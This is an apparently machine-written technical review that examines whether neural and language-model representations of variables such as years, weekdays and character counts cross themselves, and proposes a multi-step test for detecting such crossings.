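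They also studied stimuli with several variables. In one version, each first-layer neuron responds to only one variable, so the second layer's response is a sum of separate contributions from each variable, as in superposition. In the other, each first-layer neuron responds to a combination of all the variables. With enough neurons, the first version had larger local errors than the second (about √3 times as large for three variables) and more frequent global errors, though each global error usually affected only one variable.

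### Hand positions in the motor cortex

Some real neurons have irregular tuning curves like these. Lalazar, Abbott and Vaadia (2016), in *Tuning Curves for Arm Posture Control in Motor Cortex Are Consistent with Random Connectivity*, recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys that held a hand still at different positions. The neurons' firing rates had a part that changed linearly with hand position and a highly irregular part.

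Blanco Malerba and colleagues fitted their model to these recordings, which covered 27 positions in a cube 40 centimetres high. They chose the width *w* so that the simulated tuning curves were about as irregular as the real ones, and took each neuron's noise from the data. They compared the model with a population whose firing rates changed linearly with position.

With few neurons, the linear population was more accurate because the irregular one made too many global errors. The irregular population became more accurate at about 40 neurons. Its advantage levelled off at about 100 neurons because global errors had almost disappeared, and its root mean squared error was then about 40% lower than the linear population's. Lalazar and colleagues estimated that a similar number of neurons controls an individual muscle in this task.

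This evidence for an efficient irregular code in the motor cortex is indirect. The accuracy figures come from simulated neurons tested on 9,261 positions, not from decoding the monkeys' own activity. The fit matched how irregular the tuning curves were, not how close the responses to distant positions came to each other. With only 27 measured positions, a near-crossing between them could easily go unnoticed.

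### What carries over to language models

The noise calculation applies to any vector with Gaussian scatter, and the tube argument applies to any curve of bounded size, including one on a normalised residual stream. But the exponential accuracy of random codes requires each neuron's noise to be at least partly independent. In a language model, the scatter comes from the rest of the input and can move many coordinates together. If it moves activations along the line between the average activations for two values, adding coordinates that vary in the same way does not make those values easier to distinguish.

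Large scatter can also be harmless if it lies outside the subspace that represents the variable, as it mostly did in Gupta and colleagues' experiment with weekdays and clock hours. Under superposition, the scatter is not Gaussian noise but the sum of other variables' curves. If there is only one other variable, with the curve φ₂, two values *a* and *b* produce the same activation only if

φ₁(*a*) − φ₁(*b*) = φ₂(*d*) − φ₂(*c*)

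for some values *c* and *d* of the other variable. If the two curves lie in subspaces that share only the origin, this can happen only where the first curve crosses itself, however large the second curve is.

The distance between two values also depends on which subspace a component reads. Projecting from 4,096 dimensions to a random 64 shrinks a typical distance by a factor of √(4,096/64) = 8. If the noise has the same standard deviation σ in every direction, the projection leaves σ unchanged. Two values whose average activations are 24σ apart in the residual stream would then be about 3σ apart after the projection, and a readout would confuse them about 7% of the time. A trained projection can preserve more of the distance, so the distance has to be measured in the subspace that the component reads.

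Checking a whole curve requires comparing, for every pair of values that are far apart, the distance between their average representations with the scatter along the line joining those averages. The language-model results described so far do not include this comparison. They mostly give average errors, which can't separate local errors from global ones. For example, the error of about five characters for Claude 3.5 Haiku's character counts could consist entirely of local errors with a standard deviation of 5, or of local errors with a standard deviation of 4 plus a 70-character mistake in about 0.2% of cases.

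## Has anyone shown that a language model's representation does not cross itself?

No published study has searched a language model's curve or surface for crossings over the whole range of a variable. The leading theory assumes that there are none. Some measurements taken for other purposes suggest that crossings between distant values are unlikely for years, release dates and weekdays. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because it shows that different prompts have different representations, not that different values do. Other researchers object that activations don't form a manifold, so there may be no curve or surface to test.

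### An assumption in the theory

Modell and colleagues describe a variable as a compact set of values with a distance between any two of them. Their continuous correspondence hypothesis is that a continuous, one-to-one map sends each value to a unit vector in activation space. Because the set is compact, the map is then a homeomorphism onto its image, so the curve or surface formed by the vectors has the same topology as the set of values. For example, a circle of dates becomes a loop and can't become a figure eight. The reasoning is sound, but the hypothesis already excludes crossings by assuming that the map is one-to-one.

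Their second hypothesis is that, for nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on the distance between the values and falls as that distance grows. This rules out cusps but not crossings. For example, the circle wrapped twice, *t* ↦ (cos 2*t*, sin 2*t*), satisfies the hypothesis, because two values a distance *d* apart have a cosine similarity of cos 2*d*, but it maps the opposite values *t* and *t* + π to the same point.

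Modell builds the same assumption into his definition of a representation. The Manifold Probe's results are still useful as evidence, because it doesn't impose the assumption when it fits a curve, so the fitted curve could cross itself.

### What the order of the years rules out

The neighbour graph that Modell and colleagues built for the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small can be used as a direct check. When the years are sorted by their distance from 1900 along this graph, their order matches the calendar with a Spearman correlation of over 0.99 and a Kendall correlation of 0.97. The Kendall correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

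Suppose that the curve crossed itself at 1930 and 1970. The graph would link the two strands there, so the shortest path from 1900 to 1970 would be about 30 steps long instead of 70. The years between 1950 and 1970 would come out in reverse order, and many others would be out of place. If the years are evenly spaced along the curve and the two merged years are *L* years apart, counting the misplaced pairs gives a Kendall correlation of

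1 − 2(*L*/100)²

as long as at least *L*/2 years follow the later of the two. For 1930 and 1970 that is 0.68. If a single crossing caused the whole shortfall between 0.97 and 1, the merged years would be only about 12 apart. A crossing between years several decades apart is therefore hard to reconcile with the measurement.

The activations in this check had passed through a sparse autoencoder, but that doesn't weaken the conclusion, because the autoencoder's output is a function of the activation and so can't separate two years whose activations coincide. A bigger weakness is that the graph shows a crossing only if some sampled activations lie close enough to the crossing to link the strands. Modell and colleagues also warn that such graphs are prone to short-circuits and that researchers often have to prune links by hand. Pruning a link because it joins distant values may delete the evidence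 of a crossing.

For the dates of the year, they found a correlation of 0.97 between distance along the graph and the number of days between dates. A link in the graph between, say, March and September would have lowered this correlation. But they used only one text for each date, so the result doesn't show how much the representation of a date varies from text to text.

### What a linear readout can prove

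If the average prediction of some linear readout always rises with the value, the curve of average activations can't cross itself, because two values with the same average activation would have the same average prediction.

Modell's results for release dates in Llama 2 7B come close to meeting this condition. For a given readout, the function that best matches its predictions is the average prediction at each value, up to shift and scale. At every layer, the best-predicted function of time was very close to the year itself, which rises throughout. This is good evidence that works released decades apart have different average activations. The evidence is weaker for shorter intervals, because the fitting procedure penalises functions for bending and so could smooth away a short stretch in which the true average levelled off or fell.

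A high average score is much weaker evidence. The linear probe for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku has an R² of 0.985, which implies a mean squared error of about 28 if the counts from 1 to 150 are equally common. If two counts *a* and *b* share an average activation, the probe gives them the same average prediction. Their mean squared errors then sum to at least (*a* − *b*)²/2, which adds at least (*a* − *b*)²/300 to the mean over all 150 counts. This minimum exceeds 28 only if the counts are more than about 92 apart. The score is therefore compatible with 30 and 120 sharing an average activation, although a plot of the average prediction for each count would reveal it.

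### The shortest tour of the week

Gupta and colleagues ran a check on weekdays that proves more than they used it for. In each model, they looked for the shortest closed tour through the seven days' average activations in the full activation space. Of the 360 possible tours, the shortest always visited the days in calendar order.

A shortest tour never crosses itself, in any number of dimensions. If the side from *A* to *B* met the side from *C* to *D* at a point *X*, we could replace them with sides from *A* to *C* and from *B* to *D*. By the triangle inequality, the new sides are no longer than the paths through *X*, which have the same total length as the old sides. Unless all four points lie on one line, the new tour is strictly shorter, so the old one wasn't the shortest. The seven-sided figure that joins the weekdays in order therefore doesn't cross itself in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral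 7B or GPT-2 XL.

The result also limits how close some near-crossings can be. If two sides of equal length pass each other at right angles at their midpoints, the gap must be at least 71% of a side's length, because otherwise swapping would shorten the tour. Two strands that run side by side in opposite directions could come closer.

### How plots, averages and splines can mislead

Even a plot with three components can show crossings that don't exist, because a page or screen flattens it to two dimensions. Modell and colleagues therefore show each of their curves from two angles. A real crossing appears in every view, but a false one usually moves or disappears when the angle changes. Surfaces are harder to judge, because a sheet can cross itself in the first three components without crossing itself in the full space.

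Averages have the opposite problem, since they can be well separated even when the activations behind them overlap. Gupta and colleagues took 32,799 excerpts of web text that each ended in a weekday and projected the activations onto the plane of the weekday ring. The averages of neighbouring days were 0.90 ring radii apart, and the activations for a single day had a root mean squared distance of 0.65 ring radii from their average. If this scatter were Gaussian and equal in all directions of the plane, about 16% of a day's activations would lie closer to a given neighbour's average than to their own.

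Most of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. When the researchers gave each excerpt all seven endings and subtracted the mean of the seven activations, the scatter fell to 0.23, which reduces the 16% to about 0.3%. The lower figure applies to a later component only if it can correct for the context. A component that reads only the weekday plane can't do this, because it has no other information about the shift.

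An average can also land where there are hardly any activations. In another experiment, the prompts said that a flight left sometimes on one day and sometimes on another. Most activations stayed close to the direction of one of the two days, at a smaller radius than for a definite day. On a regular ring, the midpoint between Monday and Wednesday lies in the direction of Tuesday. Averaging the activations could therefore make uncertainty between Monday and Wednesday look like a weak form of Tuesday, although few of the activations resemble Tuesday.

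Finally, a spline is smooth whether or not the model's representation is. Wurgaft and colleagues drew their weekday curve through seven averages, so the spline alone determines the curve between them. Gupta and colleagues moved activations along such a curve in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays. At layer 28, near the output, the change was smoother. Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the parts of the curve between days represent the time of day. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

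If a spline through the weekdays crossed itself between Tuesday and Wednesday, the crossing might not merge any values that the model represents. Joining the same seven points differently could remove it.

### Do token embeddings form a manifold?

*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the idea that a language model's representations form a manifold. It tests the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before any processing, by counting how many others lie within a distance *r* of each one. On a manifold of dimension *d*, the count grows in proportion to *r*^*d*, so a plot of its logarithm against the logarithm of *r* is a straight line with slope *d*. A significant change of slope is evidence that the vectors do not form a manifold.

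They also tested a looser structure called a fibre bundle, which can have different dimensions at different scales. A narrow strip, for example, looks two-dimensional close up and one-dimensional from further away. For a fibre bundle, the slope can fall as *r* grows but can't rise, so a significant rise is evidence against this structure as well. A near-crossing would produce such a rise because, on a curve, the count grows steadily until *r* reaches the second strand and then jumps.

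| Model | Tokens | Tokens that reject a manifold | Tokens that reject a fibre bundle | Median dimension at small *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 |

The rejections make up only about 0.1% of each vocabulary, at a significance threshold of 0.001. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing. Without such a correction, chance alone would produce about 50 rejections in GPT-2. But the smallest p-value for each model stays below 0.01 even when multiplied by the number of tokens, so at least one irregularity per model is probably real. Each irregularity could be a point where the set of vectors isn't a manifold, or one where a manifold bends very sharply. The estimated dimension also varies greatly from token to token,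 whereas a single manifold has the same dimension everywhere.

### When do irregularities reach the output?

Robinson and colleagues also prove a theorem about what the rest of the network does with such irregularities. Suppose the token vectors lie inside some manifold of dimension *d*, the activation space has ℓ dimensions, and the prompt has *w* tokens. Collect the network's response over *m* output tokens, with *m* no larger than *w*. If

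*m*ℓ > 2*wd*

then a generic transformer embeds the set of prompts in the responses, so any irregularities in that set persist. This is Whitney's condition again. The prompt has intrinsic dimension at most *wd*, the response consists of *m*ℓ numbers, and the second number must be more than twice the first.

With the median dimensions in the table and a full context window, Mistral 7B needs 97 output tokens and Pythia 6.9B needs 217, well within their windows of 4,096. GPT-2 would need 1,038 and Llemma 8,193, more than their windows hold. All four models satisfy the condition with the dimensions that the researchers estimated at larger *r*, which are between 5 and 14.

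An embedding preserves the irregularities of the input, but it also maps different inputs to different points, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the network to create new crossings. However, the theorem applies to generic transformers, and a trained transformer need not be generic.

The same paper also makes a related argument that a longer prompt can't consistently smooth out the irregularities. It relies on a lemma that if the product of a manifold and another space is a manifold, the other space is one too. This is false in general. R. H. Bing showed in 1959 that the product of a line and a certain non-manifold is ordinary four-dimensional space. The lemma does hold for a simple crossing of two curves, whose product with a line is two sheets that cross.

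### Dimension zero, or no stable dimension

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, raise a more basic objection. A language model has finitely many tokens, so its token vectors are a finite set, and a finite set has dimension zero. The same is true of later layers, because there are only finitely many possible prompts of limited length.

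They add that common estimators of intrinsic dimension don't track the true value. Almost all neural networks are built from functions that stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, and such functions can't increase dimension. Yet in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, the estimates rise over the early layers. The estimators use the ratio of a point's distances to nearer and further neighbours. In these layers all the distances grow by similar amounts, so the ratios approach 1 and the estimates rise.

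Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, where they examined the layer 9 activations of tokens in BERT, an older language model from Google. One estimator gave a dimension of 14.2 for 1,000 activations and 10.3 for 5,000. Another gave anything from 17 to 69, depending on how many neighbours it used, although it correctly gave 2 for a torus in the same 768-dimensional space whatever the number of neighbours. Two ways of estimating the tangent space at a token agreed only slightly more than random subspaces would.

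### A named variable is a different object

In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) replies to Robinson and colleagues that activations after the first layer depend on context, unlike the initial token vectors, and may form a manifold even if the token vectors don't. The distinction is reasonable, since a token's initial vector can't encode how many characters precede it in the line. But Mabrok hypothesizes that the manifold is smooth and embedded, which again excludes crossings, and supports this partly with the kind of dimension estimates that Schulte and Rügamer criticise. No finite set of activations can by itself contradict the hypothesis, because a smooth curve without crossings can pass through any finite set of points in three dimensions. The BERT activations that gave no stable dimension also depended on context.

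A better reply is to study one named variable at a time. Mackey and colleagues give a good reason why the full cloud of activations, which mixes everything that a model represents, would not be a manifold. If each activation is a sum of a few of the many things a model can represent, the cloud consists of pieces of different dimensions that meet at edges. For example, an activation that involves a date and a colour can vary in more ways than one that involves only a date. In a small network, they found that estimates of the tangent space from nearby activations were noisy because the neighbours came from different pieces. Each variable in the sum can still have its own smooth curve.

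Dimension zero does not prevent us from checking for a crossing either. We can test whether the averages for 40 and 110 characters coincide even if no continuous curve exists, because the test involves only two points. Even for a true curve, an estimate of dimension would not show whether it crosses itself, because a figure eight has dimension 1 everywhere, including at its crossing.

### A test for crossings

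Nobody has run the full test below, but its parts come from published methods and the arguments above. The first step is to choose a variable, a layer, a token position and a family of prompts, for example character counts from 1 to 150 at the last token of the text.

The first step is to measure the distance in the full activation space between the averages for every pair of values that are far apart. If "far" means at least 20 characters, there are 8,515 pairs. Straight segments between neighbouring averages form a curve. If neighbouring averages are never more than *s* apart and two segments cross, each segment has an end within *s*/2 of the crossing, so an average on one segment lies within *s* of an average on the other. The curve therefore cannot cross itself between distant values if every distant pair is more than *s* apart. The second step is to compare each distance with the scatter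 along the line that joins the pair. If the distance is at least six standard deviations, a readout along this line would rarely confuse the two values.

These distances need a correction for noise. With 25 prompts for each value and independent scatter of σ in each of 4,096 dimensions, two measured averages would be about σ√(2 × 4,096/25) = 18σ apart even if the true averages coincided, so an exact crossing would look like a wide gap. The correction is to split the prompts for each value into two independent halves, compute the difference between the two averages in each half, and take the dot product of the two differences. The expected value of this dot product is the true squared distance, which is zero at a crossing.

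The same correction, applied to the distances between neighbouring averages, gives the speed along the curve. A speed close to zero indicates a fold or a cusp, which a comparison of distant values can miss. Speeds can differ a lot even on a well-behaved curve. Modell and colleagues found that distances between years in GPT-2 small fit the logarithm of 2019 (the year GPT-2 came out) minus the year. On that scale, the speed at 1999 is about six times the speed at 1900.

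The next step is to train a decoder on some of the prompts and tabulate its errors on the rest by true and predicted value. A cluster of errors far from the table's diagonal, such as 40 read as 110, would indicate a crossing or near-crossing. If a linear decoder makes these errors but a nonlinear one doesn't, the average representations of the two values may coincide even though the individual representations are distributed differently. The absence of such errors means little without enough prompts. If 25 prompts with the value 40 produce no distant errors, their true rate could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

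Persistent homology, which counts the lasting loops in a set of points, can check for a crossing without comparing values in pairs. A curve for character counts should have no lasting loop, but a crossing would create one. Dates already form a loop, so a crossing would create a second. Tinarrage (2019), in *Recovering the homology of immersed manifolds*, showed how to confirm that a crossing caused the extra loop. Adding the tangent direction at each point as extra coordinates separates the two strands of a figure eight, leaving only one loop. A drop in the number of loops after this step suggests a crossing.

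The method requires the strands to have different tangents where they meet. Tinarrage estimates tangents from nearby points, which biases the estimates near a crossing because the points come from both strands. With a named variable, one can instead compute the tangent from neighbouring values of that variable. Even then, the method would miss a circle that wraps twice around itself, since the two values at each point have the same tangent.

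The next step for any suspected pair, such as 40 and 110, is to test whether the model can tell the values apart. The test uses two prompts that differ as little as possible except in the variable, and replaces the whole activation for 40 with the one for 110. The common method of adding the difference between two averages to the activation would have no effect, because that difference is zero at a crossing. If the model behaves as if the count were 110 after the replacement, the activations differ in a way that it uses. If nothing changes, the same replacement can be made with a third value, such as 75. If that changes the output, later layers probably can't distinguish 40 from 110 at this point in the network. If it doesn't, the model may be getting the count from somewhere else.

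In a related procedure, *MAxBench* (2026) samples points from a fitted spline, inserts them into a model, and checks whether the outputs express only valid values of the concept and cover all of them. A curve with a crossing could pass both checks, because the shared point still gives a valid value. Finding the crossing would require comparing each output with the value at which the spline was sampled.

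Researchers would then have to repeat these measurements in each subspace that a component reads, after any normalisation, because a projection can add crossings. In a model with 1,000 attention heads, 8,515 pairs of counts would require more than eight million comparisons. Some pairs will look close by chance, so researchers would need to confirm each suspected crossing on new prompts. A crossing confined to one head can still be harmless, like the fold in Haiku's boundary head.
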